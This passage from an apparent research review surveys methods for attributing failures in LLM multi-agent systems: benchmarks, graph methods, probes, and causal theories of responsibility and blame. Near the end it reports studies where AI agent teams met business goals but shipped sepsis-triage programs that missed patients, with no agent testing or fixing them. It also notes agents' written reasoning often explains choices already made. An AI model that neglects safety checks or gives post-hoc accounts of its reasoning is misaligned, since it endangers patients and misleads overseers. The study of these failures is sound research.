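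An agent's written reasoning can also mislead by explaining a choice that the model had already made. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate a question. In cases where an agent went on to change its answer, they made it answer right after it read the others' messages, before it wrote any reasoning. This early answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of cases with Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4% with Llama 3.1 8B and 48.5% with Gemma 4 E4B. Because the reasoning often came after the choice, it is weak evidence of what persuaded the agent.

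Batra and colleagues also ran a control in which the agents reconsidered the same questions without seeing one another's messages. Some still changed their answers, though the early answer matched much less often (22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%). So an agent that changes its answer after reading a message might have changed it even if it hadn't read the message.

### Exposure, calculated influence and measured influence

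The simulator in *Belief Cascades* logged every post each agent saw, so exposure could be compared statistically with changes in view. When two persuaders competed, each post an agent saw directly from one of them was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 towards that persuader's side. Over a run, these shifts added up to between a fifth and a third of the scale. With one persuader, the association was close to zero and its direction varied between models. The paper describes these results as associations, not causal effects, because nobody reran the simulations with particular posts removed.

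Liu and colleagues, whose model separates exposure from realised influence, calculate influence with a formula. Each source gets a score $s_{ij}$, which is agent $i$'s exposure to source $j$ multiplied by that source's standing in the network. The source's share of influence is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the width of the agent's attention. With two sources scoring 0.6 and 0.4, the stronger gets 60% of the influence when $\beta = 1$, 79% when $\beta = 0.3$ and 53% when $\beta = 3$. In the experiments, the system then shows each agent only the sources that make up 90% of its calculated influence. This is useful for studying when a group starts to follow a few prominent members, but it doesn't show whether a particular message in an existing log changed anything.

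Li, He and colleagues measured the influence of communication channels in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026). They blocked one channel between two agents at a time, ran the group again on the same question, and recorded the change in its score. They also ran each version five times to see whether the final answers became less consistent. Because repeating this for every new group was impractical, they trained a program to predict which channels mattered. Cutting the others reduced the amount of text processed by 20% to 26%, while average accuracy rose slightly.

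This shows that many channels contribute little, at least on the mathematics, general-knowledge and coding questions in the tests. But a channel can carry several messages, so the result doesn't identify which one mattered. The method also sets negative effects to zero, because its purpose is to find the channels that help. Someone investigating a failure needs those negative effects. For example, if blocking the channel from Tax to Biller produced a correct invoice, the method would record that channel's effect as zero.

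### Reading compared with rerunning

A few studies compare a model's reading of a log with what happens when researchers remove something. Chidichimo's study is the closest to the problem here. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the 2,520 constructed conversations to name the messages that supported the violation, and it picked exactly the planted ones in 2,516. Those messages ought to have influenced the deciding agent, but in about a third of those conversations the agent didn't favour the violation or the messages hadn't made it more likely.

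A separate test showed the same weakness. Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had to predict whether the messages would lead the agent to break the rule. Given one conversation where the agent usually broke the rule and one where it usually didn't, each ranked the two correctly about 68% of the time. Within the harmful conversations alone, they did no better than chance.

The planted messages were probably easier to spot than those in the deployment test, where agents wrote their own. Before seeing the agent's decision, Astra named an average of 4.3 messages, while the removal method selected 2.7. Astra's choice included all of the selected messages in 66% of cases and matched them exactly in 6%. Exact agreement is a strict standard, however, because different sets of messages can work equally well. When Chidichimo repeated the removal analysis on decisions from a different game, the analysis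 selected the same set 41% to 63% of the time.

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model could judge the effect of removing whole agents. The model estimated how a group would have done on a Minecraft planning task without some of its members, and the researchers then ran the group without them. The estimate was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the smaller group failed. GPT-5.4 was no more reliable than the smaller GPT-5-mini. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for search agents, where how useful a document looks on its own doesn't predict how much removing it changes the search.

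None of these studies tests reply links or dependency graphs against reruns of the same log, and no one seems to have published a figure for how often a message identified by such a link changed what happened.

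## How accurately failures are traced to an agent and a step

Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Researchers can score it because a person can read a failed run and label one agent and one step as the right answer. Far fewer agent logs have labelled reply or dependency links, so most published accuracy figures are for failure attribution.

### The decisive error

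Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeds. Suppose agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$. Now correct that one action, keep everything before it, and let the later actions adjust. Call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. If the original run failed and the new one succeeds, the mistake is a decisive error. A failed run can contain several such errors, and the right answer is the earliest, at step

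$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\,\},$$

together with the agent $i^*$ that acted at that step.

The formula describes a counterfactual rerun, but the labels come from experts who judged what a correction would have done. The formula is also loose, because Zhang and colleagues let the later actions change "to ensure correctness". If that means later agents also avoid mistakes of their own, then the first mistake in any run is decisive, however trivial, because once it is corrected everything after it goes right. In practice the experts looked for the most serious mistakes, a condition that isn't in the formula.

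### The Who&When dataset

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The program CaptainAgent assembled the teams behind 126 of the runs, one team per task, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps. The tasks are practical questions that require web searches, files or calculation. The logs include each agent's output but not its input.

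Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent and step responsible for the failure, gave the reason, and noted whether they were sure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the expert. They discussed the uncertain labels until everyone agreed, and then each checked another's work. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log.

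Each log went to a single expert at first, so the process doesn't show how often two people working separately would have chosen the same step. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on their own dataset, TraceElephant. In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model on the logs. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds, so a harmless early slip ends the search. In the third, it picks the half of the log it judges to contain the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left. A wrong choice permanently excludes the right step. A log of 128 steps takes seven choices, and if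 each is right 80% of the time, all seven are right only 21% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the responsible agent most accurately, at 53.5%, when it read the whole log, and the step most accurately, at 14.2%, when it went through the log step by step. Both figures are averages over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the task.

The best scores on the full dataset have since risen a lot. Bakish and colleagues have the best scores on the short logs, with a system that reads a dependency graph built by an agent. The best scores on the long logs belong to EMFA, which also builds a graph and is described in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). The table gives percentages for tests in which the model didn't have the correct answer.

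| Method | Short logs: agent / step | Long logs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess (Zhang and colleagues) | 29.1 / 19.1 | 12.0 / 4.2 |
| Whole log, GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.1 / 13.5 | 53.4 / 3.5 |
| Step by step, GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | 26.0 / 15.3 | 32.8 / 8.8 |
| Halving, GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | 30.1 / 16.6 | 36.2 / 6.9 |
| Whole log, Claude Opus 5 (Bakish and colleagues) | 67.2 / 46.4 | 50.0 / 22.4 |
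| Step by step, Claude Opus 5 (Bakish and colleagues) | 54.4 / 42.4 | 58.6 / 25.9 |
| Graph built and read by agents, Claude Opus 5 (Bakish and colleagues) | 71.2 / 55.2 | 63.8 / 29.3 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7 / 50.0 | 74.1 / 32.8 |

In 2025, all three methods identified the step that caused a failure in short logs less often than random guessing would. The best system now identifies it a little more than half the time in short logs and about a third of the time in long ones.

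*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy on long logs. With plain prompting, Claude Opus 4.8 named the right step 39% of the time, and Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time. But every score for long logs is a multiple of 1/28, so the test set apparently had only 28 of them. The 39% would then be 11 correct out of 28, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

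### Why agent accuracy runs ahead of step accuracy

A log has fewer agents than steps, so the agent at fault is easier to guess than the step. Some agents also act much more often than others, which makes the agent easier still to guess.

Take an invented log of 30 steps, of which an orchestrator takes 15, a web browser 9, a coder 4 and a file reader 2. Suppose the decisive error is equally likely to be at any step. Someone who always names the orchestrator, without reading a word, gets the agent right 50% of the time. If they then pick one of its 15 steps at random, they get the step right

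$$0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{15} = \tfrac{1}{30} \approx 3.3\%$$

of the time. GPT-4o's scores on the long logs, when it read each one whole, were 53.4% and 3.5%. That doesn't prove that it was guessing, and the real logs have a different mix of agents, but an agent accuracy of 50% is weak evidence that a method has understood a failure.

Guessing based on which agents tend to fail could also work well on real logs. In Chen and colleagues' dataset, the agents that browse the web or edit code made roughly half of the decisive errors. In the long Who&When logs, the web-browsing agent made the most, and all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly ranked it first overall, even though they were wrong about many individual runs. Such totals can help a developer decide which agent to improve, but they are of little use for finding out what happened in a particular run.

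### What the inputs add

TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding system SWE-agent. Unlike Who&When, it records what each agent received at every step, along with the agents' instructions and the system's design. Chen and colleagues removed these parts in turn to see how much each mattered. The model in the table could look up parts of the log as it worked, and it was given the correct answer to the task.

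| What the model could see | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The reported 76% gain in step accuracy is relative to the initial 17%, or 13 percentage points. Without the correct answer, the scores with everything visible were 59% and 26%.

When a log records only the agents' outputs, an ignored message looks the same as one that never arrived. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset can't be reliably attributed from such logs. If so, some of the dataset's labels must be partly guesswork, and even a perfect method would score well below 100% accuracy.

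When the model could also rerun the system from the steps it suspected, step accuracy rose by only three points, to 33%, and agent accuracy by less than one point.

### The invoice under two labelling rules

Chen and colleagues also label runs differently, defining the decisive step as the first step after which every possible continuation fails. Taken literally, that would almost always be the last step, because a later agent might always notice the mistake by luck. To make the definition usable, they add that if a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the run counts as recoverable until that agent misses it. When one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later lets it through, they label the verifier's step as decisive.

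In the invoice log, the decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' rule is Tax's outdated rate in m2. Planner made no mistake in m1, and Biller would presumably have charged £500 if Tax had written "25%."

Under the missed-check rule, the decisive step is instead Checker's approval in m7, as long as somebody could still have corrected the invoice. But Biller had already sent it. If sending a wrong invoice is itself the failure, Checker was too late to prevent it, and the decisive step is Biller's m6.

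So the answer could be Tax, Biller or Checker, and a program that named Tax would be right in one dataset and wrong in the other. The missed-check rule also depends on facts that may not be in the log, such as whether Checker's instructions were to verify tax rates or only to check the spelling of the customer's name. The rule is a labelling convention and doesn't settle who deserves the blame.

### Whether recovered structure helps

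Giving a model a graph of the run usually helps it find the step that caused a failure. The graph helps less on long logs and with stronger models, and it sometimes makes the model less accurate at identifying the agent responsible.

The cleanest comparison is from Bakish and colleagues, who gave the same models the same short Who&When logs, both as plain logs and as the outputs of their three graph builders, described earlier. A second agent read the agent-built graph and opened the underlying steps as needed. Each cell gives step accuracy, then agent accuracy.

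| What the model reads | Opus 5 | Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 46.4 / 67.2 | 20.6 / 61.9 | 19.8 / 62.7 |
| Log with consecutive steps merged | 48.8 / 63.2 | 48.4 / 60.3 | 45.2 / 62.7 |
| Single-pass graph | 52.0 / 70.4 | 49.6 / 66.4 | 51.2 / 64.0 |
| Graph built and read by agents | 55.2 / 71.2 | 54.0 / 67.5 | 53.2 / 65.1 |

Step accuracy rises with every row. But for the two weaker models, most of the gain comes from merging consecutive steps, which adds no information about who used what. Sonnet 4 gains 28 points from merging and less than six more from the graphs. Merging doesn't improve its agent accuracy, so the model seems no better at working out which agent went wrong.

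I suspect these models often found roughly the right place in the plain log but gave the wrong step number. The paper doesn't test this.

Sonnet 4's mistakes fit that explanation. When the failure was at step 5 or later, it named the exact step from the plain log only 10.8% of the time, but about three-quarters of its wrong answers named the right agent. If miscounting is the problem, numbering the steps more clearly would be a simpler fix than a graph.

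In the last row, Opus 5 was correct on eight more of the 125 logs than with the merged version, but both the graph and the reader had changed. When Opus 5 received the same agent-built graph as one block of text, it scored 50.4%, lower than with the simpler graph. The ability to look things up therefore seems to matter about as much as the graph does. Chen and colleagues tested that ability without a graph, and it raised step accuracy from 28% to 30%.

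With the graph, Opus 5 found the step that caused the failure in 17 of 58 long logs, compared with 15 when it went step by step and 13 when it read the whole log. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF, the three-level graph from Wang and colleagues, with Opus 5 and got a step accuracy of 45.2% on short logs and 19.0% on long ones, both slightly below plain reading. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, where the model was given the correct answer to the task, the graph by itself raised step accuracy on long logs from 5% to 19% but lowered agent accuracy from 50% to 38%. They suspect that so much structure overloads the model. The full system, which also writes success criteria for each subtask and checks whether a suspected error started earlier or was later corrected, reached 29% step accuracy and 78% agent accuracy.

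Liao and colleagues report the largest benefit from structure. EMFA traces how an error spreads along the links, looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, and shortlists at most four possible causes of the failure. The model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed. When GPT-4o chose the possible causes directly from the log, step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 29.4% on short logs and from 32.8% to 19.0% on long ones.

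Some of that benefit may come from EMFA's prompts rather than from the links. The prompts include rules for dividing responsibility, for instance between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. Rules that match the labellers' habits would raise the score without making the diagnosis better. EMFA also scored lower with newer open models, at about 40% on short logs, which may mean that its prompts suit GPT-4o in particular.

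*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its graph method with five methods that use no graph, on six models. The graph method uses the task's correct answer. When several mistakes combine and no single correction would save the run, the paper also defines the decisive error differently, as the mistake whose correction would help most. The graph method's average step accuracy was 44.8% on short logs, against 32.3% for the best of the other methods, and 20.7% on long logs, against 16.7%. Without its second stage, which re-examines the graph around the suspected error, it averaged 17.2% on long logs, half a point above the best of the other methods.

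(Knowing the correct answer isn't always an advantage. Opus 5 with Bakish and colleagues' graph scored 52.0% on short logs with it and 55.2% without.)

### Longer logs

All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods fell to nearly 0% step accuracy on logs of 93 to 130 steps. Accuracy falls on longer logs partly because there are more steps to choose from. When Opus 5 reads the whole log, it scores 46% on short logs, about two and a half times the random score, and 22% on long ones, about five times the random score. It beats chance by a larger factor on the long logs, but still gets more than three-quarters of them wrong.

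In a long log, an answer that is a few steps off can still save a person much of the reading. When GPT-4o read the whole log, its answer was within five steps of the right one 43% of the time on the long logs. Being close means little on short logs. Bakish and colleagues' system came within three steps 84% of the time there, but in a nine-step log, always answering "step 5" would come that close for seven of the nine possible right answers, or 78%.

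In the Magentic-One runs of Chen and colleagues' dataset, step accuracy was also higher when the decisive error came later, rising from 8% for errors in the first third of the run to 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Early planning mistakes often cause no visible trouble until much later. The other two systems showed no such pattern.

Liao and colleagues found that EMFA's step accuracy did not fall much as logs grew longer, but its agent accuracy dropped on some of the longer logs. However, they split only 58 logs into six groups by length, so a single log changes a group's score by about ten percentage points.

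No log in Who&When has more than 130 steps, and the definition assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time. Neither is true of the board used in the Hugging Face attack, so these scores can't be extended to it.

### What a model's internal states contain

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models answer badly because they lack the relevant information or because they fail to use it. They recorded the internal activations of seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) at the end of each step in a log. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the failing step from the others using only those activations, and took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

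On short logs, the probes found the right step 37% to 48% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 24% for the best of three prompts. On long logs, the probes found it 18% to 29% of the time, compared with 4% to 18% for prompts.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled logs and the prompted models weren't. A probe might score well without detecting any mistake, by learning where in a run the labelled errors usually fall or which kind of agent usually makes them.

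The second experiment by Zheng and colleagues is better evidence. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text it draws on, put most of their weight on the failing step. Their method, called grafting, chooses a step by a vote among up to five of these heads and feeds the result into the heads that most affect the answer. Grafting raised step accuracy above the best prompt for all seven models, to between 22% and 38% on short logs and between 11% and 29% on long ones. Choosing the heads required labelled logs, and the method needs access to a model's internals. Opus 5 scored 51% on the same short logs with a simple prompt, so using a stronger model is currently the easier way to get a better answer.

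### Several errors at once

The invoice log contains at least three mistakes: Tax's rate, Biller's use of it after the correction, and Checker's approval. Multi-error attribution lists them all, so nobody has to decide which one is decisive. Each listed error has a type and sometimes a location in the log, and the usual score is F1.

In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) built a graph for this task that links types of error instead of steps. An arrow from one type to another means that the first tends to come earlier and makes the second more likely. For example, formatting errors tend to lead to failures in handling context. The researchers tested some arrows by repairing the first error and checking whether the second still occurred. To use the graph, a model first lists the errors it finds and is then prompted about the types that tend to follow from them.

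The graph helped models identify which types of error were present, but helped much less with locating them. On runs that answer general questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 for error types rose from 33.5 to 42.1 with the graph, while its location accuracy fell from 35.7% to 30.2%. Its score for getting both right rose only from 13.7% to 15.3%. On long coding runs, no model in the main comparison scored above about 2% for getting both right.

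The content of the graph made a difference, since a random graph with the same number of arrows did worse for four of the five open models tested. Hou and colleagues built the main graph from all the labelled runs, including the ones they tested on. When they rebuilt it without the 25 test runs, F1 on those runs still rose, by 2.4 points for one model and 8.4 for another.

In a second dataset, the task is only to decide whether each of 13 types of error occurs somewhere in a run. With the graph, most models found more of the real errors but also reported more false ones. About 70% of the correct answers are "no", so a program that always answered "no" would be more accurate than any model in the main comparison, with or without the graph.

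## From cause to blame

Even if reruns show that Tax's outdated rate in m2 led Biller to charge £480, Tax may not be to blame. It may have copied the rate from the source that Planner told it to use, and two other agents could have stopped the error later.

### When two causes were each enough

The simplest test of cause, and a basic one in law, is the "but for" test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the invoice log, Checker acted too late to stop the invoice from being sent, so we define the outcome as the customer still having a wrong invoice when the group finishes. We also assume that a rejection by Checker would have led to a corrected invoice. Under that assumption, Tax, Biller and Checker all pass the test, because any one of them could have prevented the outcome alone.

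Planner passes too, since without m1 there would have been no invoice. To avoid blaming agents that did nothing wrong, we can compare what each agent did with what it should have done, instead of with doing nothing. Planner then no longer passes, because m1 was already right. The calculations below use this comparison, so they depend on a prior judgement about what each agent should have done.

The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Add a second agent, Archive, that also reports 20%, and suppose that Biller charges 20% if either agent reports it. If Tax had reported the right rate, the invoice would still have been wrong because of Archive's report, and vice versa. By this test, neither agent caused the error.

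The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. It starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that state how each depends on the others. In plain terms, A is a cause of B if

1. A and B both happened;
2. under some contingency, meaning some change to the other facts, B would have depended on A, and the contingency alone would not have removed B;
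3. A contains nothing superfluous.

Tax's report is now a cause. If Archive had reported 25%, the outcome would have depended on Tax.

The second condition also has to exclude events that came too late to be causes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy counts as a cause if the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, but not if it also contains which rock hit. Likewise, Archive is not a cause if it posted its 20% after Biller had sent the invoice, but a model that omits what Biller had read by then would count it as one.

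Halpern later simplified the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) so that a contingency can only hold other facts as they actually were. Under this version, the cause in the Archive case is the pair of reports, and each report is part of a cause. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern compares his approach with a repair from legal scholars, Wright's NESS test. Under that test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Tax's report forms such a set with Biller's use of it and Checker's approval, and Archive's report forms another with the same two steps.

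### Degrees of responsibility

A cause can matter more or less. Chockler and Halpern measure this with a degree of responsibility,

$$\text{dr} = \frac{1}{1 + k},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so $k = 0$ and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each has degree 1/6.

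In the original invoice log, Tax, Biller and Checker each have degree 1. When Archive also reports the old rate, Tax and Archive each have degree 1/2, while Biller and Checker stay at 1. The degrees needn't add up to 1, because each measures how close an agent was to being decisive, not its share of a total.

The measure is coarse in some cases. Chockler and Halpern admit that it assigns degree 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election, though a voter in the larger election might reasonably feel less responsible.

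### What Biller could have believed

Degrees of responsibility ignore what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the average degree of responsibility over the situations $s$ that the agent considered possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each one:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_s \Pr(s)\,\text{dr}(s).$$

They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Because none of them knows who has it, each of the ten has blame 1/10.

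Biller's responsibility is 1 whether or not its "Noted." (m5) answered Law's correction, but its blame depends on which reading is right. If "Noted." answered the correction, Biller had accepted that the rate was 25%, and might have thought it 98% likely that an invoice at 20% would be wrong. Its responsibility is 1 in the situations where the invoice is wrong and 0 in the rest, so its blame is 0.98. If "Noted." answered only Prices, and Biller had missed the correction, it might have thought there was a 5% chance that Tax's rate was out of date, which makes its blame 0.05.

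Those figures leave out Checker. If Biller expected Checker to catch nine wrong invoices out of ten, it would expect a wrong invoice to get through only a tenth as often, and Biller's blame would fall to about 0.10 on the first reading and 0.005 on the second. So under the formula, an agent that knew the figure was wrong can reduce its blame by trusting someone else to notice. Few people would accept that excuse, which is a good reason not to use the number alone.

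An agent can also be at fault for not knowing something. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if it is judged by what the doctor believed. A lawyer would argue that the doctor should have read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure, and would judge the blame by what those steps would have revealed. In a group chat, Biller had m3 in its input, so the lawyer's argument applies on either reading of m5. On a shared board, it applies only if Biller should have checked for new messages before charging.

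If the investigator can't tell which reading is right, averaging 0.98 and 0.05 gives about 0.5, which fits neither case. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) propose in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that an agent should never get more blame merely because the investigator is uncertain. They call this principle Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Their version concerns uncertainty about how agents choose their actions, but applying the same principle to m5 would give Biller 0.05.

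### Dividing the bill

The seller owes £100 in tax on the order but charged only £80, so the error costs the seller £20. If Tax, Biller and Checker came from three companies, somebody might want to divide that loss among them. Degrees of responsibility can't be used as shares of the loss because they don't add up to a fixed total.

The Shapley value, from game theory, can. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if a wrong invoice results when the agents in the set $S$ do what they actually did and all the others act correctly, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ agents, agent $i$'s share is

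$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

This amounts to switching the agents from correct to actual conduct one at a time, in every possible order, and counting how often each agent's switch produces the wrong invoice. In the original log all three mistakes are necessary, so the wrong invoice appears only when the last agent is switched. Each agent comes last in a third of the orders and so gets a third of the blame. The table compares this with the case where Archive repeats the old rate.

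| Agent | Degree, original log | Share of £20, original log | Degree, with Archive | Share of £20, with Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 1 | £6.67 | 1/2 | £1.67 |
| Archive | – | – | 1/2 | £1.67 |
| Biller | 1 | £6.67 | 1 | £8.33 |
| Checker | 1 | £6.67 | 1 | £8.33 |

Tax's share of the blame falls by three-quarters because another agent made the same mistake, while Biller's and Checker's shares rise even though their conduct is the same. American tort law often doesn't work this way. Chockler and Halpern cite the principle that a defendant's responsibility doesn't shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, the injured party can recover the whole sum from any defendant able to pay.

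Shapley values avoid double counting. Shah points out that when two steps cause a failure only together, testing each step separately gives effects that add up to about 2, as if the failure had happened twice. In a simulated case of this kind, with a known total of 0.91, Shah's program assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and almost nothing to a third, irrelevant one. The program samples orders at random because ten agents already have 1,024 possible sets $S$, and each set needs several reruns.

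Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic found that an agent that starts performing better can receive a larger Shapley share of the blame, even when the other agents' behaviour is unchanged. The Banzhaf index, a related method, can assign more total blame than there was loss. Their own method avoids both problems but leaves part of the loss unassigned.

### What the causal model has to contain

All these numbers come from a causal model that somebody had to write. Chockler and Halpern take the model's equations as known when they calculate responsibility. The Shapley calculation requires the outcome for every combination of right and wrong conduct, including combinations that never occurred.

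Agents that react to each other make this harder. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) imagine a bodyguard who puts an antidote in the victim's water and an assassin who sees this and poisons the wine instead. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. The paper's alternative definition considers what each agent knew when it acted, and counts only the assassin's choice as a cause. In simulated card games, correcting for problems like this changed the players' degrees of responsibility, with the largest total change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the method.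 The calculations assume that the investigator knows each player's strategy and every chance event in the game, and nobody has that knowledge for a language model.

A log can't supply the missing knowledge. As Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, explain, several models can fit the same observations and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular run. Reruns narrow the range without closing it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Biller invoices £480 in 92% of reruns with m2 and 60% without it, and treat those rates as exact. Of the runs in which Biller saw m2 and charged £480, the share in which m2 made the difference is at least

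$$\frac{0.92 - 0.60}{0.92} \approx 35\%$$

and at most $0.40/0.92$, or about 43%. An assumption that m2 never prevents the error would settle on 35%, but the data can't confirm it. Tax's responsibility in the run that actually happened might be 1 or 0, and the investigator can only give odds.

### Duties and omissions

Law could have objected again after Biller sent the invoice, but it didn't. Its silence passes the but-for test just as Checker's approval does, and so does the silence of every other agent that could have spoken up. Blaming Checker in particular requires a duty, which depends on its instructions, as with the missed-check rule in the attribution benchmarks. Checker is at fault only if those instructions included verifying the tax rate.

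In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) build duties into an automated audit using four questions from negligence law: whether the agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach contributed to the outcome, and how much harm followed. An agent can therefore be a cause without being culpable. If Tax looked up the rate exactly as instructed and the source was out of date, Tax has a degree of responsibility of 1 but has breached no duty. An agent can also breach a duty without causing harm, as Checker would by approving a correct invoice without reading it.

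The finding of culpability depends heavily on the choice of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases. They also gave school mathematics problems to teams of agents, each with three solvers and an aggregator whose declared duty was to combine their answers properly. In 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the aggregator were causes, so blaming only the solver that made the mistake would have missed the aggregator's part.

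Omissions are especially hard for a model that reads logs, because a log has no entry for a message nobody sent. Du and Chen simulated accidents in which a worker was hurt during maintenance after a supervisor failed to order a halt. Language models asked who was to blame chose an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the prompt listed the silent supervisor as a candidate. In simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the models always named someone, even though the prompt allowed the answer "NONE". Du and Chen's own system scored perfectly on these cases, but it uses the same definition of responsibility as the answer key, so the scores mainly show that the program applies that definition correctly.

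### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Agents in a team may do less to prevent harm than the same model would do alone. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

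In one of their tasks, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

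Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. They used a model to check each transcript for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix the problem. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced it to 4, so they accounted for 84% of the advantage. The model that checked the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its ratings, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation. The explanation is also less general than the 84% suggests, because in a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models, and all five were Claude models.

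Giving one coder responsibility for the whole program's safety and permission to change anyone's files helped in most cases. This worked most reliably when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements at the start. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines the term more strictly. Responsibility is diffuse if two or more agents each had a way to prevent the outcome whatever the others did. Biller and Checker both had one, assuming that Checker could have withdrawn the invoice. Tax didn't, because Biller could have ignored a correct rate. Naumov and Tao prove that if agents decide in turn and see all earlier moves, the only way to rule out diffusion is for the process to reach a point where one agent alone can choose among all the outcomes. They call this an "elected dictatorship".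 Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead resembles one, though the theorem is about who could have prevented a harm and doesn't predict whether anyone will try.

The sepsis teams are a difficult case for every measure in this section. Any coder could have tested and repaired the program, so each has a high degree of responsibility. But each may have done their assigned part as instructed, in which case no coder breached a duty. The fault would then lie in how the manager divided the work, or with the people who set up the team without assigning anyone to check the result.

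### Who answers for an agent

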